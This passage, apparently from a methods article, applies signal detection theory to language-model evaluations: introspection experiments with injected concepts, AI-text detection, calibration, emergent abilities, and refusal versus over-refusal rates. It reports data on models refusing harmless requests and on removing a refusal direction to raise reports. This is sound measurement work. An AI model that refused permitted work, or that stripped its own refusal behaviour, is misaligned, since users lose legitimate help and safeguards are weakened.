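Counting the answers to the factual questions could have missed it too, because the same rise in log-odds has very different effects depending on where a question starts:

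| Chance of "yes" without injection | 0.01% | 2% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance after a rise of 3.2 in the log-odds | 0.2% | 33% | 73% | 96% |

A model that is certain humans can't breathe underwater will keep answering no, even if the injection biases it toward yes as much as it does on the detection question. Hahami and colleagues saw the bias because they compared log-odds.

The same model did far better when yes was not one of the possible answers. In one task, the experimenters injected a concept into one of ten sentences and wrote the start of the model's reply so that it had to continue with a sentence number. It picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. In another task, they made injections of different strengths into two sentences, and the model picked the stronger one up to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They ran every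 pair again with the strengths swapped so that a preference for the first or second sentence would cancel out. In both tasks, accuracy fell to chance when they injected the concept at later layers.

A general push toward yes can't produce these results, so information about the injection does reach the model's answers, but the model may not be noticing an injection. A change in the first few layers is much like a change in the words, and the altered sentence may simply attract attention. In a version with five sentences, every attention head in the layer after the injection shifted most toward the altered one. Researchers could test this explanation by keeping the injections and asking an unrelated question with the same ten answers, such as which sentence is longest. If the model still favors the altered sentence, it is not responding to the question about injections.

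Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, gave the forced-choice tasks to six models with 1 to 26 billion parameters. All except the smallest beat chance at their best settings. Training the smallest model on the sentence task raised its average accuracy on that task from 9.6% to 60.6%. The paper also reports that the training transferred to comparing strengths, where accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing gives 50% on that task.

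### Larger open models

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of its coherent answers and Llama in up to 32%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). The models named the right concept much less often, in at most 14% of answers for Qwen and 13% for Llama. When Qwen named a wrong concept, that concept was "apple" three quarters of the time.

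Injections caused little general bias toward yes in these models, but they did bias the models toward yes on questions that resembled the detection question. At many layers, the models said yes about as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about themselves. Lederman and Mahowald then focused on settings where the rate for another model was low. At one of these settings, Qwen still reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either of these, so it probably has some sensitivity to injections, but much less than the raw detection rate suggests.

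In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed the injection before asking about it, so that it could affect the answer only through the model's stored activity for the earlier text. With a prompt explaining how a model might detect an injection, the probability of yes in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. For questions whose answer is obviously no, the probability of yes changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. As the table suggests, this is weak evidence against a bias toward yes, because a probability that starts at 0.001% would stay below 0.1% after an equal rise in log-odds.

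Ambiguous questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are a better test of whether injections push all answers toward yes. A rise equal to the detection question's would take a question from 50% to 99%, but these moved by at most 8 points, which rules out a uniform push. However, questions that the model often gets wrong, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?", shifted by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts they shifted more than the detection question did. Part of the effect may therefore come from injections disturbing answers the model is unsure of.

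*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) credits a model with detection only when it reports injections more often than it makes false reports. The base version of Gemma 3 27B fails this test, because it reported an injection in about 40% of trials with one and 42% of trials without. The assistant version made no false reports and detected 10.8% of injections. When the experimenters removed the direction in its activity associated with refusal and injected at the same strength, detections rose to 63.8% and false reports to 7.3%.

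The paper concludes that refusal training hides much of the model's ability, but the gain may come entirely from a lower criterion, with the model reporting more readily at the same sensitivity. The new rates give a d′ of 1.8. The old rates would give the same d′ if the true false-alarm rate had been 0.1%, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

The paper also has evidence that some injections do more than push the model toward answering yes. If detection came from a single direction that favors yes, reversing a vector should reverse its effect. But for 23% of the pairs of concepts that the model detected easily, adding the difference between the two vectors and subtracting it both led the model to report an injection.

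The same intervention can raise sensitivity under one prompt and bias under another. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), adding a direction to a vision-language model raised its rate of reporting injected concepts from zero to 80% under one prompt. The model identified the right concept in 39% of trials and gave one false alarm on 12 neutral images. Under another prompt, the same direction produced false alarms in 83% of trials.

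### What this implies for frontier models

The result for Llama 3.1 8B does not show that Claude's reports came from bias. Lindsey found no rise in yes answers to unrelated questions, and Hahami and colleagues themselves suggest that the problem may not arise in larger models. The results from the two largest open models support this suggestion.

A narrower bias is harder to rule out. If injections make Claude more likely to agree that something strange has happened to it, unrelated questions won't reveal this. Naming the injected concept correctly doesn't rule out this bias either, because a steered model tends to mention the concept anyway. A yes caused by bias, followed by a word caused by steering, would look the same as a successful detection. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering Qwen before it began its answer, it named the concept correctly much less often. The newest model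 Lindsey tested was Opus 4.1, so any claim about a current model requires running both the experiment and these stricter controls on that model.

Models that report an injection may be responding to anything unusual, not to the injection specifically. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed the ordinary test, often reported these as injections. They could not tell these trials from real injections even when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the available answers.

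### When sensitivity falls below chance

As with GPT-5.4-mini's confidence ratings in the previous section, a bias that affects every trial equally can't explain sensitivity below chance. A preference for answering "human" lowers every text's "AI" score by the same amount, so it doesn't change which of two texts scores higher. Even a model that always answers "human" has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so its d′ is zero.

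Laubrock found similar reversals when open models judged three collections of German texts. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, separated AI from human texts well in all six model families. Their median d′ was 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often near chance or below it. For the assistant version of Qwen3-8B on the newspaper segments, d′ was −1.01, which means it would give a random AI segment a higher "AI" score than a random human segment only 24% of the time.

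The likely cause is that the models rely on the wrong cues. Most assistant models treated long words and nouns as signs of AI, but the AI messages in the chat collection used more verbs than the human ones. Laubrock showed how this can happen by training a base model on about 2,000 correctly labeled news texts. Its d′ on the newspaper segments rose to 2.18, compared with −0.06 after the same training without those labels. On the chats, its d′ fell from 0.04 to −0.58. Apparently, the features that distinguish AI news from human news are more typical of human writing in chat messages.

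Assistant training lowered the sensitivity of the authorship answers by 0.34 on average, but it can also correct reversed answers. The base version of Apertus had a d′ of −0.88 when judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", meaning it called false statements true more often than true ones, although a probe identified every true statement. After supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of assistant training, the model's answers were also perfect.

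This argument does not apply to the injection experiments, where the injection can change the bias on signal trials alone. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B the explanatory prompt that had helped Qwen, its balanced accuracy fell from 75% to 38%. An injection that makes a model less willing to say yes could cause this drop even if the model did not misread the evidence.

Laubrock also tested whether changing the bias leaves d′ unchanged, as signal detection theory requires. The prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Raising the stated share moved the criterion toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the criterion could not move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. Across all 72, the criterion moved by 1.19 on average, while d′ changed by only 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction.

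The separation is good but not perfect. The change in d′ was statistically reliable in 28 of the 72 comparisons, compared with about four expected by chance. A change of 0.14 is also nearly half the average effect of assistant training, so differences of that size between models mean little unless the prompts are identical.

### Controls for response bias, in order

The cheapest controls come first, and each deals with an explanation that the earlier ones leave open.

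1. Run trials without the signal. They expose a model that says yes regardless, like the Gemma base model. They cannot expose a bias that the signal itself causes. Report the number of trials along with the rate, because zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%.

2. Ask unrelated questions with known answers while applying the same manipulation. If yes rises as much on these as on the main question, the effect is a general push toward yes. Some of the questions should start at about the same probability of yes as the main one, and some should resemble it closely, like the question about another model. Compare changes in log-odds where possible.

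3. Reverse the wording, for example by asking whether the model's activity is free of injected thoughts. A preference for the word "yes" now counts against detection, so an effect that survives both wordings does not come from that preference. The reversed questions in FlipAct exposed a preference for "no" in the same way.

4. Swap the positions of the answers. This rules out a preference for whichever option comes first. In Laubrock's study, the base version of OLMo 2 called 89% of the chat messages AI with the options in one order and none with the other. Labels need the same treatment. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), models could still locate an injection when the experimenters shuffled the labels, but accuracy varied substantially with the set of labels and their order.

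5. Use forced choice, which takes "yes" out of the task. The options should not include the injected content, since steering toward "death" makes the word "death" more likely whether or not the model has noticed anything. Sentence numbers avoid this problem. Adding a "none" option and some trials without an injection, as *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* does, also shows whether the model picks a sentence when nothing has changed.

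6. Read the answer probabilities where they are available. They can reveal sensitivity that an extreme criterion hides. Laubrock could measure d′ even though, in 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

Confidence ratings can serve the same purpose when probabilities are unavailable. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) asked eight open models whether their computation had been altered. In 11,216 paired trials on two of them, the AUC was 0.5007, almost exactly chance. One, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer every time, but its confidence in that answer was lower when its activity had been altered, with an AUC of 0.647. Alterations might lower a model's confidence in any answer, so the unrelated questions are needed here as well.

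## How the choice of metric changes the result

Two researchers can reach opposite conclusions from the same model's answers because they use different metrics. Every measure of sensitivity implies a rule for how hits and false alarms rise together as a model becomes readier to respond. If the model's answers follow a different rule, a change in readiness looks like a change in ability. In the earlier example of models A, B and C, which was a mild case, the most sensitive model had the lowest balanced accuracy.

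### The trade-off behind each metric

Suppose a model reviews programs for security flaws under two prompts. Under the lenient prompt it should flag anything doubtful, and under the strict one it should flag only clear flaws. The prompts change only the cut-off, which is the strength of evidence above which the model flags a program. The evidence is normally distributed for both kinds of program, with a standard deviation of 1 for sound programs and 1.25 for flawed ones, and the means are 1.5 apart.

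| | Lenient prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 79% | 50% |
| False alarms | 31% | 7% |
| Accuracy, if half the programs have flaws | 74% | 72% |
| Hits minus false alarms | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Hits divided by false alarms | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| d′ | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| d_a | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| AUC, from the full range of evidence | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Accuracy favors the lenient prompt and d′ favors the strict one, though the model separates flawed programs from sound ones equally well under both.

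Hits minus false alarms stays constant only if every extra point of false alarms brings one extra point of hits. That would be true of a model that either detects a flaw with certainty or guesses. With equal numbers of flawed and sound programs, accuracy is the same difference on another scale. Dividing hits by false alarms assumes the two rise in proportion. The formula for d′ assumes two bell curves of equal width, while d_a allows the widths to differ.

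AUC avoids these assumptions but needs many cut-offs. An AUC computed from a single pair of rates equals balanced accuracy, here 0.74 and 0.72. Five cut-offs, from a six-point confidence scale, give 0.81 if they run from −0.5 to 1.5 on the evidence scale and 0.80 if they run from 0.5 to 2.5. Both are too low because the calculation joins the points with straight lines, and the size of the error depends on where the points lie. Token probabilities provide so many cut-offs that this error almost disappears.

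### Why more data makes it worse

With 100 flawed and 100 sound programs per prompt, a standard significance test would detect a difference in d′ between the two prompts about 10% of the time. With 1,000 of each, it would do so 56% of the time, and with 10,000, almost always. At that largest size, the difference in accuracy would also be significant, but in favor of the other prompt. Repeating the experiment with the same metric would reproduce the researcher's mistake.

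*Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* (Levi, Danino and colleagues, 2026) used simulated memory experiments to measure how often a metric shows a difference in sensitivity when only the criterion differs. The simulations covered 1,962 designs, each run 10,000 times. A sound measure should show a false difference in 5% of runs. When the two bell curves had widths in the ratio 0.8, which is typical of human recognition memory, d′ showed a false difference in 100% of runs with 100 participants and 256 trials per condition. The rate for AUC from five cut-offs also approached 100% when the criterion shifted a lot.

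The rate for d_a stayed near 5% in most designs with bell-shaped evidence. It rose to about 10% with many participants and only 64 trials each, because so few trials give a poor estimate of the ratio of widths. d_a also failed when the evidence was all-or-none. Levi and colleagues recommend d_a for human memory, where the evidence appears to be close to normal. With a language model, the experimenter should first check that the plot of z(H) against z(FA) is a straight line.

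A similar mistake lasted for years in research on police lineups, where a witness can see people all at once or one at a time. Researchers compared the two procedures by dividing correct identifications by false ones. A pooled analysis of 72 tests with 13,143 witnesses gave a ratio of 7.72 for one at a time and 5.78 for all at once. By 2013, about a third of US police precincts showed people one at a time. Later studies with a total of 5,411 participants used ROC curves instead and found no advantage for showing people one at a time. If anything, witnesses were more accurate when they saw everyone together. Showing people one at a time had mostly made witnesses less willing to choose anyone, which raises the ratio just as the strict prompt does in the table.

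### Temperature changes more than the criterion

Temperature looks like a convenient way to move a language model's criterion, since it changes how the model samples its answers without changing the model itself. Cacioli tested this in the study of trivia answers described earlier, with 168,000 trials on three small models at seven temperatures. If temperature moved only the criterion, AUC would stay constant. It rose in all six combinations of model and question set, by 0.07 to 0.15. These are the results for the base version of Llama-3-8B on one question set:

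| Temperature | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| d_a | 1.03 | 1.24 | 1.45 | 1.51 | 1.57 |
| c | −2.51 | −2.23 | −1.92 | −1.62 | −1.43 |

Over the same range, the model's accuracy fell from 59% to 34%.

Unlike the stimulus in a perception experiment, the answer being judged depends on the temperature, so changing the temperature also changes which trials count as signal trials. Many of the extra errors at high temperatures are probably answers to which the model assigns a low probability, which are easy to tell from correct ones. Errors rose from 41 to 66 per 100 answers. If the 25 new errors were all less probable than any correct answer, AUC would rise from 0.75 to about 0.85, almost the whole observed increase, even if the original 41 remained as hard to identify as before.

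The change in c is hard to interpret because the models never made a yes/no decision. Here, c describes where the answers' log-probabilities lie relative to fixed bins, so it would probably rise at higher temperatures just because the answers become less probable.

Scoring errors add uncertainty. A human check of 1,200 judgments showed that the automatic scoring had missed 30.1% of correct answers, usually because the list of accepted names was incomplete or the answer was wordy. These errors may change with temperature, because the answers do. Cacioli argues that they affect every temperature equally, since the same questions produce the same wordy answers.

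The choice of wrong answers has an even larger effect. When Cacioli compared the probability of the official correct answer with that of the model's own wrong answer, d_a was about zero in most conditions. With wrong answers drawn at random, it was between 1.7 and 3.4. A sensitivity score for factual answers therefore means little without a description of the wrong answers used.

Telling the model how serious each error would be is usually a better way to move its criterion. In *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) had GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". Some prompts warned that one of the two answers was risky. Switching the warning from one answer to the other moved GPT-5's criterion by 1.6 to 2.2 standard deviations and the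 other models' by 0.2 to 0.7, always away from the risky answer. Sensitivity mostly held steady, but in the missing-word task GPT-5's d′ differed by 41% between one of the warnings and no warning. Experiments that use such warnings should therefore report d′ under every prompt.

General instructions to be cautious may work less well. In Cacioli's study, a cautious system prompt hardly moved the criterion of the two chat models, but it made them refuse 8% to 11% of the questions and slightly lowered their sensitivity.

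### Calibration error and sensitivity

Calibration error, the usual measure of a model's confidence, ignores the trade-off between hits and false alarms. The experimenter sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Two models that are each right 70% of the time can score very differently on calibration error and AUC. Suppose the first always states 70% confidence. Its calibration error is zero, but its AUC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The second, based on an example from Servajean and Servajean, states 100% when it is right and 99% when it is wrong. Its calibration error is 0.30 and its AUC is 1. A developer could bring the second model's calibration error to zero by relabeling 99% as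 0%, but no relabeling would raise the first model's AUC.

Cacioli reports two models that the two kinds of metric seem to rank in opposite orders. At a temperature of 1, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has the lower calibration error (0.089, against 0.112 for Mistral-7B-Instruct), but Mistral has the higher d_a (1.97, against 1.39 for Llama). Cacioli concludes that Mistral is better at separating right answers from wrong ones and only needs a different criterion.

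The AUCs do not support this conclusion, since Llama, the better calibrated model, is also more sensitive by this measure, with an AUC of 0.77 compared with Mistral's 0.71. If Mistral's evidence were normally distributed, its d_a of 1.97 would correspond to an AUC of 0.92, so the evidence is clearly not normal. The binning also inflated Mistral's d_a. Cacioli divided the log-probabilities into 20 bins of equal width, and many were nearly empty for Mistral, especially at low temperatures. Bins with equal numbers of answers lowered its d_a to between 1.45 and 1.59, while AUC hardly depended on the binning.

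The comparison between the base and chat versions of Llama also depends on the metric. Their d_a values at a temperature of 1 are similar (1.45 and 1.39), which led Cacioli to suggest that chat training mainly changes the criterion. But their AUCs are 0.84 and 0.77, and the 95% intervals do not overlap.

### Judging confidence with meta-d′

Even AUC can be misleading as a measure of how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, because it also depends on how hard the questions are. For an unbiased observer whose confidence reflects exactly how far the evidence lies from the cut-off, the AUC is 0.66 when d′ on the task is 1, 0.80 when d′ is 2, and 0.90 when d′ is 3. The AUC rises because easier questions provide more evidence, even though the observer makes full use of the evidence in all three cases.

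Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the recorded confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio. A ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers. If a model has a d′ of 3 but its confidence has an AUC of only 0.80, its meta-d′ is 2 and its M-ratio is 0.67.

Servajean and Servajean propose meta-d′ as the standard measure for AI systems. In their main experiment, the three models made the same judgments without any warning about risk and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the sentiment task and 10,000 in each of the others. (A figure caption gives a tenth of these numbers, but the widths of the intervals fit the larger ones.)

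| Task | GPT-5: d′ | M-ratio | DeepSeek: d′ | M-ratio | Mistral: d′ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.86 | 3.24 | 0.69 | 3.27 | 0.90 |
| Speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.87 | 2.52 | 0.65 | 2.30 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.83 | 1.26 | 0.71 | 1.24 | 0.69 |

All the ratios are below 1, so every model's confidence reflected only part of the available evidence. In the sentiment task, the three models judged equally well, but DeepSeek's confidence was clearly less informative. In the missing-word task, GPT-5's meta-d′ was 2.7 times DeepSeek's, mostly because GPT-5 was better at the task. The remaining difference in M-ratio was too uncertain to count as meaningful. Mistral's ratio differed by 0.20 between tasks, so a result from one task may not hold for another. GPT-5 reasoned before answering and DeepSeek did not, which makes it hard to attribute the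 differences to the models themselves.

The M-ratio also has limits. Its standard form assumes bell curves of equal width, but the curves for Cacioli's models had unequal widths. Servajean and Servajean also cite recent evidence that the ratio depends partly on d′ and on a general tendency toward high or low confidence. The number of points on the confidence scale can change the result too, so comparisons should use the same scale. A model with a high ratio may still be right less than 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence, a gap that calibration error measures.

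### Thresholds created by scoring

Scoring can also create a threshold where the underlying behavior has none. In the early 2020s, researchers reported that language models acquired some abilities suddenly once they passed a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced most of these jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only when all L tokens are right, the success rate is about p^L. For answers of five tokens:

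| Chance of each token being right | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with no errors | 3% | 17% | 33% | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| Average number of wrong tokens | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

For answers of five tokens, the success rate crosses 50% when each token has an 87% chance of being right. For answers of 20 tokens, it crosses 50% when that chance is 97%. The threshold therefore depends on the length of the answer as well as on the model's ability.

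Small test sets make jumps in accuracy look sharper. A model with a 30% chance of getting each token right gets about one in 400 five-token answers right, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, even the smallest GPT-3 models scored above chance. Counting wrong tokens instead of wrong answers turned the jumps into steady improvement.

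They also found that more than 92% of the abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, appeared under either exact matching or a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps in performance disappeared under the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which a hidden score rises smoothly and the reported result flips from 0 to 1 when the score passes a cut-off.

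The choice of metric can create jumps in performance, but later work suggests that it doesn't explain all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted exam results against a model's training loss, its average error in predicting text, rather than its size. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models that differed only in their random starting point, and scored each by its loss on its worst token, a continuous measure. The models still fell into two clusters, so an average over them could hide abrupt switches.

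The statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to find jumps can miss them. It divides the total gain by a typical step between model sizes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The gain of 85 points divided by the median step of 10 is 8.5, which is too low to count as a jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looked for jumps without using task scores and found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point.

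Whether a smooth metric is the right one depends on what the score is used for. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the dispute is partly about what a score shows about mastery of the task. A sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant, so exact matching is the right score for deciding whether to rely on a model's arithmetic. The probability the model gives each correct token is more useful for predicting when a larger model will become reliable, because it improves visibly while the exact-match score is still near zero. Reporting both takes little extra work when the probabilities are available.

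### When the raters disagree

Every rate also depends on who decides what counts as a response, and for refusal, a different definition can even reverse the ranking of models. *The Curve Was Stable. The Judgment Was Not* (Kim, 2026) describes a study of how language models handle moral conflicts, such as whether to break a confidence to prevent harm. A response "collapsed" if it stopped considering both sides of the conflict, for example by offering only general reassurance. The study used 60 scenarios and more than 9,000 responses from three model families. The probability of collapse rose steadily with the randomness of the models' output, and the fitted curves had an adjusted R² of 0.93 to 0.94.

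Three trained raters judged 1,500 of the responses. Each pair agreed on about 57% of them, but chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement, so Cohen's kappa was only 0.04 to 0.05.

With enough responses, a curve based on such judgments can still be smooth and repeatable. Suppose raters say "collapsed" for 44% of the responses that truly collapsed and for 24% of the others, and that half of all responses truly collapsed. Two raters would then agree 57% of the time, with a kappa of 0.045, as in the study. As the true rate of collapse rose from 0% to 100%, the share of responses rated "collapsed" would rise only from 24% to 44%. The curve would never reach 50%, and its minimum and maximum would depend on the raters rather than the model.

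Kim settled disagreements by majority vote and further review, which helps little when agreement is this low. If the disagreement were random error, the average of three raters would have a reliability of about 0.12, and reaching 0.8 would take about 85 raters. These figures come from the standard formula, nκ / (1 + (n − 1)κ), where n is the number of raters.

The disagreement may not be random, though. Kim lists real differences in values, ambiguity and different thresholds among the possible causes. Suppose that two raters rank all the responses in the same order, but one calls the worst 10% collapsed and the other the worst 60%. Their kappa is 0.14, even though they differ only in their criterion. Asking for a rating from 1 to 5 instead of a yes or no would reveal the shared ranking. A pilot with a few dozen responses would show the problem before the main experiment. Fitting a separate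 curve for each rater would show how much the threshold depends on the rater.

### Choosing a metric

| Question | Suitable metric | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| How often will the model be right in use? | Accuracy | The test has the same mix of cases and the same cut-off as real use |
| How well does it separate signal from non-signal, given only yes/no answers? | d′ | Bell curves of equal width |
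| The same, given confidence ratings | d_a | Bell curves of any width, and at least three usable cut-offs |
| The same, given token probabilities | AUC | Many distinct values, and equal interest in every cut-off |
| How readily does it respond? | c | The same as d′, and similar sensitivity in the models compared |
| Can users take its stated confidence at face value? | Calibration error | Enough answers in each bin, and questions like those in real use |
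| Does its confidence use the evidence behind its answers? | M-ratio | The same as d′, and the same confidence scale throughout |
| Does an ability appear suddenly? | Exact score alongside a continuous one | The continuous score tracks progress on the same task |
| Do raters agree on what counts as a response? | Kappa, with raw agreement | Raters judge the same responses independently |

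## Measuring refusal and over-refusal

In a test of refusal, refusing an unsafe request is a hit and refusing a safe one (over-refusal) is a false alarm, so the formulas for d′ and c apply unchanged. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the requests and deciding which responses count as refusals.

### Using d′ and c to decide what to change

If d′ is acceptable but the model refuses too much or too little, the developer needs to move the criterion. A system prompt can do this, and so can steering or distillation, which Dong and colleagues used on questions about tools. If d′ is low, moving the criterion reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, and the model needs better training on which requests are unsafe.

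Airavata-7B, a model in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, has the second problem. On OR-Bench it refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and still produced unsafe content for 11.70% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B had rates of 0.80% and 0.16%. Across all 21 models, the two error rates had a correlation of −0.03. The correlation would be clearly negative if the models differed only in criterion and positive if they differed only in sensitivity, so they probably differ in both. However, several models produced almost no unsafe content, which makes any correlation hard to detect.

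A model can refuse fewer harmful requests because its criterion has shifted, even if its sensitivity hasn't changed. *Section 8*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, compared with 99.27% for Claude Opus 4.6. It also refused only 0.06% of benign requests, compared with 0.71% for Opus 4.6. If harmless responses count as refusals, d′ is about 5.3 for Mythos Preview and 4.9 for Opus 4.6, and the criterion c is about 0.6 for Mythos Preview and 0.0 for Opus 4.6. These estimates are rough because the rates are so extreme, but they don't suggest that Mythos Preview is less sensitive.

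Nearly all of the gap, however, came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. Making Mythos Preview refuse more on every topic would therefore be the wrong fix. Calculating both parameters separately for each topic would reveal problems concentrated in one topic.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Refusal rates on harmless requests are also needed to tell whether such instructions raise sensitivity or only lower the criterion for refusing.

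### System prompts mostly move the criterion

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested this with 72 system prompts of eight kinds, including "answer", "refuse", "clarify" and "evidence" (answer only what the evidence supports). Each kind came in three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level. A vague "refuse" prompt contains only an instruction to put safety first. An explicit one describes what to refuse, and the clearest also explains what to do in doubtful cases. Ten open-weight models responded to 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt, and three frontier models responded to a much smaller set.

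The main results are effect sizes in partial eta squared, which is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. The kind of prompt had an effect of 0.286 on the criterion and 0.080 on d′. Clarity had an effect of 0.188 on the criterion and a non-significant effect of 0.014 on d′. All 13 models refused more readily under "refuse" prompts than under "answer" prompts.

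Partial eta squared depends on the noise as well as on the size of an effect, so the actual shifts are easier to interpret. This table converts the largest ones into refusal rates for a model that is otherwise average:

| Largest shift between kinds of prompt | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| c falls from 0.55 ("answer") to 0.30 ("refuse") | 74% → 81% | 4% → 7% |
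| d′ rises from 2.25 ("evidence") to 2.46 ("answer") | 75% → 79% | 6% → 5% |

The prompts moved the criterion a little over twice as much as sensitivity, measured by the effect on z(H) and z(FA). The shift of 0.25 in c moves each by 0.25, while the shift of 0.21 in d′ moves each by only about 0.1. The choice of model mattered far more than the prompts, since average d′ ranged from 0.98 to 3.02 among the ten open-weight models.

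*PsychoSafe* (2026) reports figures that fit the same pattern. It used XSTest, which pairs safe requests that sound dangerous with similar unsafe ones. A system prompt for psychologically informed refusals raised one model's refusal rate from 59.0% to 78.5% on unsafe requests and from 13.2% to 24.0% on safe ones. By the usual formulas, d′ rose from 1.34 to 1.50 and c fell from 0.45 to −0.04. With 200 unsafe and 250 safe requests, the change in d′ is smaller than its standard error, while the change in c is about five times its standard error.

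### Weak points in the system-prompt study

The refusal analysis included only 28 to 30 requests for each of the three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 13 models shared a set of 20 safe requests and 8 unsafe ones. If a model refuses seven of the eight unsafe requests instead of six, its d′ rises by almost 0.5, so the difference between GPT-6 Astra's d′ of 3.14 and Opus 5.5's 2.88 is too small to show which model is better. The main finding still holds without these models. Among the ten open-weight models, the kind of prompt had a larger effect on the criterion (partial eta squared of 0.360) than on d′ (0.063).

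The choice of requests is a bigger problem for the absolute values of d′. Of the 600 unsafe requests, 400 come from HarmBench, while all the safe ones come from XSTest. A model could tell many of the unsafe requests from the safe ones by their style or by how openly harmful they are, without making the finer distinctions that XSTest was designed to test. This affects comparisons between prompts less, because each model answered the same requests under every prompt. Repeating the analysis on XSTest's own 200 unsafe and 250 safe requests would be a simple check.

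The judge was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model and one of the 13 under test. In the check against a human rater, it agreed with the rater on 18 of 21 refusals but on only 5 of the 27 responses that the rater labeled "safe help". In those responses, the model under test withheld the harmful part and offered something useful instead. All the responses in the check came from the frontier models, so it does not cover the ten models that provide most of the data.

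Only outright refusals counted, so a response that declined to help with a crime but suggested a legal alternative was scored as a miss. Clarifying questions, which made up about a third of all responses in the full experiment, didn't count as refusals either. Part of the shift in the criterion, c, may therefore be a change in how models decline. If a "refuse" prompt changed "I can't help with that, but here is a support line" to an outright refusal, c would fall even if the model gave harmful help just as often.

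### Can models predict their own refusals?

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) applied the same formulas to models' predictions of their own refusals. The signal was an actual refusal, and the response was a predicted one. The study gave four models 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, at five levels of harm, each in three wordings. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request, then responded to it in a new conversation.

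| Model | d′ | c | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% |

Llama predicted refusal much too often, so it had the lowest accuracy despite the second-highest d′. Its published d′ and c imply that it wrongly predicted refusal for about 22% of the requests it answered, which is not quite consistent with the 31% reported for those in its "safe" group.

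Many of the predictions were easy because the models refused only 0.3% of requests at the middle level, which Gondil had labeled borderline and which made up a third of the set. At the next level they refused 57%. A useful control would be to have a different model predict the same refusals. If its predictions were equally accurate, the results would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

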